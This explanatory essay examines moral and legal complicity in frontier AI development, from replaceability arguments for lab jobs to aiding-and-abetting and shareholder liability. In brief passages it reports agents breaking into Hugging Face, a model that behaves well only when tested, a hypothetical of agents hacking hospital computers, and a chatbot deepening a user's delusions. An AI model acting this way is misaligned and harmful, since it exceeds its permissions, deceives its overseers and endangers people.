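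The philosopher Bernard Williams published this story in 1973 to attack utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results. A consequentialist would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will advance more slowly. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates this from a second objection, that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, but a utilitarian would expect him to set it aside as soon as someone else is ready to do worse. If the work would make him miserable,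 a utilitarian would treat his misery as squeamishness he should try to get over.

AI researchers who fear a catastrophe face a similar choice when a developer offers them a job. But they rarely know who would take the job instead, and the developer isn't trying to build a weapon.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the older chemist's reasoning to careers in general. He imagines Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, the charity would have hired a slightly worse doctor who saved nine, so her decision to take it saves only one more life a week.

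By the same reasoning, a person who takes a harmful job adds less harm than the job itself does. If Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company, the company will probably emit no more carbon dioxide than it would with another engineer. It might emit less because she cares about the climate, and she can also give away much of her salary. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

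MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but thinks that many graduates have no deep commitment against the job they are considering, and that others misunderstand their own commitments. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. By this reasoning, a woman who refuses to join a developer because she fears a catastrophe is making a mistake if joining would make one less likely. That is true if her concern is how dangerous the world is, but not if she is committed to not building dangerous AI herself, as George may be to not making weapons.

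Comparing an AI researcher to George or Schindler also has a practical problem. Both men would reduce the harm by doing the job worse than their replacements. Developers try to hire whoever will do the job best, so a new capability researcher will probably speed up AI more than the runner-up would have. She could work slowly on purpose, but she would be deceiving her employer and might not keep the job for long.

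80,000 Hours, the careers advice nonprofit that MacAskill co-founded, later apologised for having sometimes presented replaceability too simply and used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explains that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. It adds that most non-consequentialist theories forbid harming people even if someone else would otherwise harm them, so it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him.

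As an invented example, suppose that an engineer's work would add 10 units of risk and her replacement's would add 8. If the developer is certain to replace her, she adds only 2 units by taking the job. But if there is a 30% chance that it would leave the post empty, she adds

10 − (0.7 × 8) = 4.4 units

which is more than twice as much.

Even when a developer fills the post, the person it hires is no longer available to other employers. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. If Maya turns down a job at Anthropic, the company might hire Luis, who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. OpenAI then hires someone from a bank, which has to find a replacement too. To work out what Maya's refusal achieved, we would have to follow the chain to its end. If the supply of good researchers runs out along the way, one of the developers ends up with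 fewer of them.

### What difference does the type of work make?

Most jobs at a frontier developer help it move faster. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) includes sales, fundraising and human resources among these jobs, as well as research on more capable models. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models speeds up AI the most, and that fine-tuning and building applications matter less. The second judgement is out of date, because developers have since made large gains by training models further after pretraining.

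Capability work could still reduce the risk if it keeps an unusually careful company ahead of reckless ones. Slowing research might also backfire. If chips keep improving in the meantime, AI could later advance in a sudden jump, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes both possibilities seriously but recommends avoiding capability jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them.

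Some people take capability jobs to gain skills that they hope to use for safety later. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that one more researcher adds only a 6,000th to the field, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. This estimate probably understates the effect of joining the much smaller group that trains frontier models. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject the argument but is wary of it because people could use it to excuse unethical work.

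Safety researchers inside a developer can study its newest models, use its computing power and talk to the people who decide when to release a model. But they may make the company look more responsible than it is, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist regulation. Critics say that some safety jobs are almost symbolic, because the researchers can't keep up with the rest of the company or stop a release. Defenders reply that even a powerless employee can see what is going on, talk informally with capability researchers who would otherwise talk only to one another, and blow the whistle if something goes badly wrong.

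Outside researchers, at universities, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, don't add to a developer's staff and can usually criticise it more freely than employees can. Their work can still speed up the race. If they publish a method that makes models more reliable, every developer can use it, including the reckless ones. When a test reveals a model's weaknesses, the developer also learns what to fix before selling it. A favourable outside review may reassure customers about a product whose worst dangers nobody knows how to test for.

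### Does safety research help to sell AI?

Customers want AI systems that do as they are told, so safety research can also make the systems easier to sell and help pay for the next model. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (described earlier), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended research on the method in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, so chatbots would soon have become useful without it. He also thought researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose work people can't easily judge.

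The second argument has held up well, as we saw earlier, but the first is harder to assess. Even if another method would have produced a good chatbot within a year, delaying the commercial race by a year might have been valuable. 80,000 Hours says that human feedback has arguably sped up the field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. It also calls the question of which research has done so very controversial.

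Safety researchers can help avoid contributing to the harm by considering whether developers would do the same work without them. If customers will pay for an improvement, developers have a strong reason to make it themselves, so a safety researcher who works on it mostly makes it arrive sooner. She adds more safety by working on dangers that customers don't notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Protecting a model's weights from theft is another good candidate, because it does little to make the model more capable.

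### What do career advisers recommend?

People who run job boards or give career advice may affect the race more than most employees, because one adviser can influence hundreds of careers. They can send talented people to the most useful safety jobs, or supply developers with able staff who end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. People have also complained that its job board listed posts such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, which help the companies grow but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

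Its current advice on working at a frontier developer is "it's complicated". It thinks such a job is the best option for some of its readers, particularly in alignment, security or the design of company safety policies, while other jobs there could be extremely harmful. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed up AI. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, noting that developers' high salaries and fast hiring suggest they are short of talent. It also recommends alternatives, including the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, METR and university research groups.

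80,000 Hours has made its advice slightly more cautious. An earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed as an advantage that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, while the current one lists "some roles". 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are relevant to readers considering a job at Anthropic, though they don't make the advice wrong.

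### Why did Carlsmith and Karnofsky join Anthropic?

Despite his fears about AI, Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he concedes that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving its wording won't help much. Writing "do not take over the world" is far easier than building a system that reliably obeys it. He thinks the work is worth trying anyway, partly because it suits his background, and he also expects to learn a lot about how developers operate.

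Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on this. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen it, and so do harm. But a particular employee's work can counteract this, and he knows safety researchers at companies he thinks worse than Anthropic who seem to him to be doing the right thing. He relies largely on intuition here rather than detailed argument. His intuition may be right, but he might be inclined to judge people he knows kindly.

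He also considers the view that people who want to restrain AI development should do so from outside AI companies. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but thinks somebody also has to use the time a pause would provide to work out how to make AI safe. Insiders can promote restraint too, by sharing credible evidence of danger. He is less able to answer the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

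Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, defends working there more forcefully. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says developers don't all wish they could slow down together, because too many of them don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, these developers would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and would recruit its staff. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he thinks AI would slow down only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

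He sees three ways for a leading developer to reduce risk. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, make rivals compete to look responsible, and show the world what powerful AI can do. He compares the first with campaigns for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded while he ran it. Campaigners asked companies for pledges instead of waiting for governments to ban cages, and he estimates that companies kept about half of the pledges, maybe more. The campaigns worked because the change was cheap. He accepts that this approach can only reduce the risk from AI somewhat, and that only government rules that bind every company could bring it down to a low level.

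Karnofsky acknowledges that he isn't neutral. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage, and he says this is partly why he works there, since nobody would see him as independent if he worked at a nonprofit. He doesn't think everyone worried about AI should make the same choice.

His description of rival developers looks less certain than it did in 2025, because in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said they supported some form of restraint. He was right if they were only being polite, but if they meant it, there is more of a coordination problem than he allowed, and a company that keeps racing contributes to it.

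### Do money and colleagues change people's minds?

Some critics argue that nobody should work at a frontier developer, even on safety. They think the company's incentives will push almost any job towards building more powerful AI, and that people good enough to be hired could do useful work elsewhere. This seems too strong for someone who protects a model from theft or is ready to expose serious wrongdoing. But the critics are right that new recruits may change more than the company does. If everyone in an office expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, some of them must be wrong, and a newcomer among thousands of employees is likely to be one of them. MacAskill warned in 2013 that colleagues may corrupt idealistic people in lucrative careers.

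Money can also affect people's judgement. One reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. An Anthropic employee replied that he had argued internally for expensive safety measures and had never noticed himself thinking about his shares. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word, but thought his friends and his secure, prestigious job probably biased him more than the shares did.

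Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now. He wants to give some of the money away, but he also values security, freedom and the ability to help his family. He says he will reconsider if his role or the situation changes. Developers could remove the conflict by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Paying them less instead would make safety work less attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money.

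Employees can also make it easier for themselves to leave. 80,000 Hours advises them to save money, keep friends outside the company and stay in touch with people who share their concerns. Another suggestion is to announce in advance what would make them resign, so that they can't later change those conditions unnoticed. MacAskill recommends something similar for people who plan to donate their earnings, and one Anthropic employee in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay has made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. The pledge reduces his personal gain, though he might still want the shares to rise so that his charities receive more.

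### Did employees slow the race in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, some employees put public pressure on their own companies. Business Standard reports that Jon Benton left Anthropic around the end of August and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned soon afterwards. On September 8, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts got more than 100 million views and that he left before his stock options vested. The timing of his departure makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating the danger to enrich himself.

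*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from employees of frontier developers, received 1,386 signatures. Amodei made his own call to slow down after the letter, on September 12, and the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed. Anthropic also moved technical staff to alignment and security work, which partly addresses Benton's complaint.

Employees may deserve less credit than the timing suggests. Business Standard calls Coxon's resignation the latest trigger for the debate, but several important steps came before it. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. In August, OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. On September 6, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the industry had to keep safety work in step with AI's progress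 or coordinate to slow down. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was advancing much faster and there was now far more evidence of what it could do. He also seems unlikely to have worked out a three-step plan for the whole industry in the four days after Coxon's posts.

The letter is more likely to have influenced him. The title of his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, closely resembles the letter's, and a chief executive can't easily ignore what hundreds of hard-to-replace researchers think. Altman also said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI. Still, the same break-ins probably alarmed both employees and executives, so the two groups might have called for a slowdown independently. Drafts of the essay and internal messages from August would help settle this, but neither company has published them. On the present evidence, the employees probably made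 it easier for their leaders to speak out, and may have led them to do so sooner, but we can't credit the employees with the pauses.

Earlier resignations had mixed results. Researchers left OpenAI's team on superintelligent AI in spring 2024, reportedly because the company hadn't given them the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. But a public outcry that May made OpenAI stop financially pressuring departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

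Employees have far more power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped bring Altman back in 2023. They weren't trying to slow down AI, but the episode shows the limits of the older chemist's argument to George. A developer can usually replace one researcher who refuses to train a model, but it would struggle to replace most of its researchers at once.

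## Can outsiders be held liable in law?

An investor or supplier could share moral responsibility for what a developer does and still owe no damages in court. To win damages from an outsider in the United States, a victim normally has to show that the developer committed a legal wrong that caused an injury, and that the outsider knowingly gave substantial help in committing that wrong. The main injury suits against backers of AI companies concern the deaths of individuals, so they are only a rough guide to how judges would treat a claim about a catastrophe.

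### What counts as helping with a wrong?

Secondary liability is liability for another party's wrong. American judges often start from section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of injuries that many courts follow, though it isn't itself law. Under this section, someone who gives another person substantial assistance or encouragement is liable for the harm that person causes if he knows that the person's conduct breaches a duty. A helper can be liable without that knowledge if his own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim.

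The best-known application is *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. She wasn't at the house and didn't know he planned to break in that night. The court still held her liable for the killing because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she had helped him profit from. The judges weighed six factors: the kind of wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

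Hamilton's partner was in the business of burglary, so almost any help with the business was help with a crime. Building AI models is lawful, so a person who gives a developer general support hasn't necessarily helped it do anything illegal.

### How far has the Supreme Court narrowed the rule?

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it. The Court held unanimously that these allegations were not enough to support a claim that the companies aided and abetted the attack.

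The justices accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But the companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family hadn't alleged facts showing that the companies knowingly gave substantial help with the attack. General help to an organisation is enough only if it is so pervasive and deliberate that it amounts to help with everything the organisation does. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but they didn't say how much, so the Court had no reason to call the money substantial assistance.

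The Court also considered knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one calls for strong evidence of the other. In a related passage quoted by Courthouse News, the Court said that the more remote the connection between the help and the injury, the more a plaintiff must show that the defendant helped intentionally.

Mexico lost a similar case in June 2025. It had accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Supreme Court held 9–0 that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted those sales, so a federal law protecting the gun industry barred the suit. The justices had little doubt that some dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the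 manufacturers had helped with. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice just because it fails to make an independent retailer obey the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) went further, though only for copyright. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices of illegal song copying on its customers' connections. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for this, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider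 induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and Cox had done neither.

If judges applied the *Cox* rule to every kind of injury, chip makers and cloud companies would almost never be liable, because their products have many lawful uses. But the Court decided each of the three cases under a different federal law, and most suits over AI injuries rely on state law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that courts could read *Taamneh* as a guide to aiding and abetting wherever a statute doesn't define it. A critic in Lawfare objects that the Court in effect rewrote the antiterrorism law, since Congress had told judges to follow *Halberstam*. State judges may find the Court's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to adopt it for state injury law.

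Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasons, and she described an older and broader rule. Under that rule, a court can treat someone as intending a result if he knew it was certain or substantially certain to follow from his act. A man who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone can be liable for the shooting, even if he hoped it wouldn't happen.

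Even this broader rule would be hard to use against someone who supports a frontier developer. An investor who accepts Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is far from certain that a catastrophe will follow. A victim's lawyer could reply that the investor only has to know that the developer is acting negligently, and that taking a 10% risk with everyone's lives is obviously negligent. That is a decent argument, but under *Taamneh* an aider is liable only once somebody has committed an actual tort, meaning a wrong for which a court can award damages. If the risk never causes an injury, there is usually nothing to sue over, even if the supporter is morally complicit in exposing people to it.

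### What happened when people sued Google and Microsoft?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after spending months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Google's alleged role. The founders had developed a chatbot model at Google. In 2021, Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start Character Technologies. In 2023, Google began renting specialised chips to the company in exchange for a note convertible into shares. The next year, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired both founders.

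Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and on that assumption she allowed two theories of Google's liability to go ahead. The first was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had substantially participated in building it into the product. She noted that just publishing technology that Character Technologies then imitated wouldn't have counted as supplying a component. This should reassure researchers elsewhere whose published methods developers use.

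The second theory was aiding and abetting. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrong, since ignoring warning signs isn't enough. The judge found this plausible because Google's staff had studied the dangers of the model on which Character.AI was allegedly based. Garcia also had to allege substantial assistance, which excludes routine business services. The judge distinguished Google's computing services from Twitter's platform because only sophisticated customers could get Google's services and Google had allegedly adapted them to Character.AI's needs.

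Google told Law360 that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and hadn't designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). It also asked permission to appeal early. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and Chamber of Progress supported the request in a joint brief (NetChoice, 2025). They argued that liability for providing cloud services conflicted with *Taamneh*.

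Their objection is partly persuasive. Every large cloud contract involves some tailoring, and banks also adapt loans to the borrowers they choose, so tailoring alone seems a poor test of liability. Google's alleged knowledge of a particular defect is a better reason to let the claim continue. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

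In the other case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reports. The estate also sued Altman, and its complaint calls the suit the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

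The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of a ChatGPT model after OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release it a day before a Google launch, according to a summary by AllMind AI. This is so far only an allegation, but if a court found it true, it would be some of the strongest evidence yet that racing led a developer to cut back on safety.

Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit over his own death. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026, while the Adams case was still under way, a judge refused to halt the estate's suit because the state case might not resolve all the same issues. The order didn't decide whether Microsoft was responsible for anything.

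Both cases depend on what the backer allegedly knew or did, not only on the money it provided. That could discourage backers from being careful. A backer that studies a model's dangers gains knowledge that a plaintiff can use against it, and one that insists on approving releases may be held liable for what it approves. A backer that asks no questions may be legally safer. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

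Microsoft has also faced an aiding-and-abetting claim from Musk, who accused it of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company. In January 2026, a judge refused to throw out the claim before trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). To win, Musk had to identify a specific wrong, but he did not have to show that anyone was injured.

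### Why don't shareholders have to pay?

Shareholders normally have limited liability: they can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't owe the company's debts. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares for $8,300 in the public offering can lose at most $8,300, however much harm the company does. Without this protection, a saver would have to investigate every company in her index fund in case one of them ruined her, and few people would invest in companies they didn't control.

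Courts make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, when shareholders abuse the company's separate status. Under the Florida test used in the *Garcia* ruling, a plaintiff must show that a shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, used the company for fraud or another improper purpose, and thereby caused the injury. An ordinary investor's conduct falls far short of this.

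Limited liability doesn't protect investors from claims over their own wrongs. The Adams estate also sued 20 unidentified OpenAI employees and investors (So, 2025, *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft*). To win against an investor, the estate would presumably have to show that the investor not only owned shares but also did something wrongful, such as pushing for a dangerous release.

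In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed removing shareholders' limited liability when a company injures people who never agreed to deal with it. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest, but a stranger whom the company poisons has no chance to bargain. Limited liability therefore lets shareholders keep the profits from a dangerous business while its victims bear part of the losses.

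Under the proposal, each shareholder would pay for unpaid damages in proportion to the shares she owned. Suppose that Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, caused $3 trillion more damage than it could pay for. The investor with 100 shares owns about one part in 180 million of the company, so she would owe about $16,600, as well as losing the $8,300 her shares were worth. To stop people from selling as soon as trouble appeared, Hansmann and Kraakman would normally hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims first sued or, if earlier, when managers realised that suits were very likely.

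Joseph Grundfest, a former US securities regulator, objected in 1992 that investors would get around the rule. Foreign funds and shell companies that American courts can't easily reach would buy shares in risky companies, and other investors would use financial contracts to profit from those shares without owning them. Janet Cooper Alexander, a specialist in court procedure, argued the same year that a state court often has no authority over shareholders who live elsewhere. Collecting $16,600 from each of several million people would also be slow and expensive.

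California made shareholders pay a proportionate share of company debts until 1931, so the idea isn't absurd, but its companies didn't have millions of shareholders around the world. Applied to AI, the rule would also make savers pay even though they can't outvote Anthropic's founders. Hansmann and Kraakman could answer that savers don't need control, because they would pay less for shares in a dangerous company and so make its expansion more expensive. This would work only if investors took the danger seriously, and they could easily ignore a small chance of catastrophe while the shares were doing well.

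### Can the threat of a lawsuit prevent a catastrophe?

Liability works best when a company can pay for all the harm it might do. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called a company's inability to do so the judgment-proof problem. A company with $1 million has no more to lose from causing $1 billion of harm than from causing $1 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, a little less than American regulators typically use, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would do $8.3 quadrillion of harm. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay less than 0.02% of that. After the worst disasters, there might also be no courts, or nobody left to sue.

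In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to make developers pay for such risks while they still can. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse. Courts normally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also make developers liable for some AI accidents even if they had taken reasonable care, and require them to carry insurance.

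As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that costs $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion, but the developer couldn't pay for it afterwards. If the smaller accident happens, the court therefore adds

(1/1,000 × $10 trillion) ÷ 1/10 = $100 billion

in punitive damages. Before releasing the model, the developer faces a 1 in 10 chance of paying $101 billion, which comes to $10.1 billion. That equals the total expected harm, so a selfish developer has the right incentive to be careful.

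American constitutional law may not allow this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 100 times. The Court has also considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused, which Weil could cite in support of a larger award. But if judges capped the punitive award at nine times the compensation, the developer's expected bill would fall from $10.1 billion to $1 billion, about a tenth of the expected harm.

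A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert put it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $1 trillion by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. And the method works only if a smaller accident happens first. If a model behaved well until it was capable of causing a catastrophe, a court might never be able to impose the damages.

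Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging developers before any accident. The government would cover the risks that private insurers can't, and developers would have to pay it fees based on experts' estimates of how dangerous their systems are. Those estimates would be just as uncertain as a jury's. Either scheme would affect outsiders indirectly, through higher prices for customers and lower profits for shareholders.

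### What do the UN and the OECD expect of businesses?

Businesses also have responsibilities that no court enforces directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm. The clothing industry has simple examples of each:

- A company causes harm if its own factory locks the fire exits.
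- It contributes to harm if it doubles an order at the last minute, knowing that the supplier will force people to work through the night.
- It is directly linked to harm if a supplier uses child labour to make its shirts, against the terms of the contract and without any encouragement.

A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to compensate the victims. A company that is only directly linked to harm through another company doesn't have to compensate them, but it should use its leverage to change what the other company does. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more, for instance by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether doing so would make things worse.

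The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the same three categories in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Under its 2018 guidance, a contribution must be substantial, which rules out minor or trivial ones. The 2023 version of the Guidelines expressly covers companies that finance or use technology as well as those that develop it.

Under 2017 OECD guidance for institutional investors, even a fund with a small stake can be directly linked to harm by a company it owns shares in. Norway's national contact point, an office that handles complaints under the OECD Guidelines, had already applied them in 2013 to the manager of Norway's oil fund, which owned less than 1% of the steelmaker POSCO. POSCO's planned plant in India threatened to displace thousands of people. The office criticised the manager for having no adequate strategy for identifying human rights risks in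 most of its investments. A contact point can mediate and publish criticism, but it can't award damages.

The Guiding Principles cover potential as well as actual harm, and an AI catastrophe would plainly violate the right to life. It is less clear whether a company is "linked" to a danger that the whole industry creates, or how probable the harm has to be. But under the Principles, companies should deal first with the harms that would be most severe or impossible to undo, which is a good reason not to ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe.

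### How would these rules apply to particular supporters?

A graphic designer who pays $20 a month for Claude would almost certainly not be liable for what Anthropic does, because her payment isn't substantial assistance and she doesn't know of any particular wrong that it helps to commit. She could still be liable for harm she herself causes with Claude. The UN and OECD standards don't apply to her because they are for businesses.

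They do apply to a bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude. If the bank uses it to reject loan applicants because of their race, the bank causes the harm and may be breaking the law. The bank is at most directly linked to the risk from training the model. It should therefore use its leverage, perhaps by asking to see independent safety audits before renewing the contract, but it wouldn't owe compensation for a disaster that Anthropic caused.

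Limited liability protects the investor with 100 shares, and she doesn't lose that protection by voting or asking questions at the annual meeting. If she owns Anthropic shares through a pension fund, the fund has a responsibility under the OECD guidance to look for serious risks and press the company to reduce them. She can complain if it doesn't, but she probably can't make it act.

A cloud supplier that also owns shares in a developer is much more exposed to liability. Several of the *Halberstam* factors count against it, since it provides an enormous amount of help, over many years, to a company it works with closely. Its best defence is its state of mind, because it wants the developer to succeed without hurting anyone, and a general belief that AI is dangerous isn't knowledge of a particular wrong.

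That defence would weaken if the supplier learned of specific wrongdoing, for example that a developer's agents were using its chips to break into hospitals' computers, and that the developer knew this and refused to stop them. If the supplier kept the chips running and a patient died, a court could plausibly find both knowledge and substantial assistance. The supplier would cite *Cox* and say that it had merely failed to cut off a customer. The patient's family could reply that *Cox* is about copyright, and that the supplier knew who was doing the harm and could have stopped it.

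Under the Guiding Principles, the supplier would be contributing to the harm in that case. Before such a discovery, it would at least be directly linked to the risk, and it would have more leverage than almost any other outsider. It could write safety conditions into its contracts, including a right to suspend service if a developer loses control of its agents.
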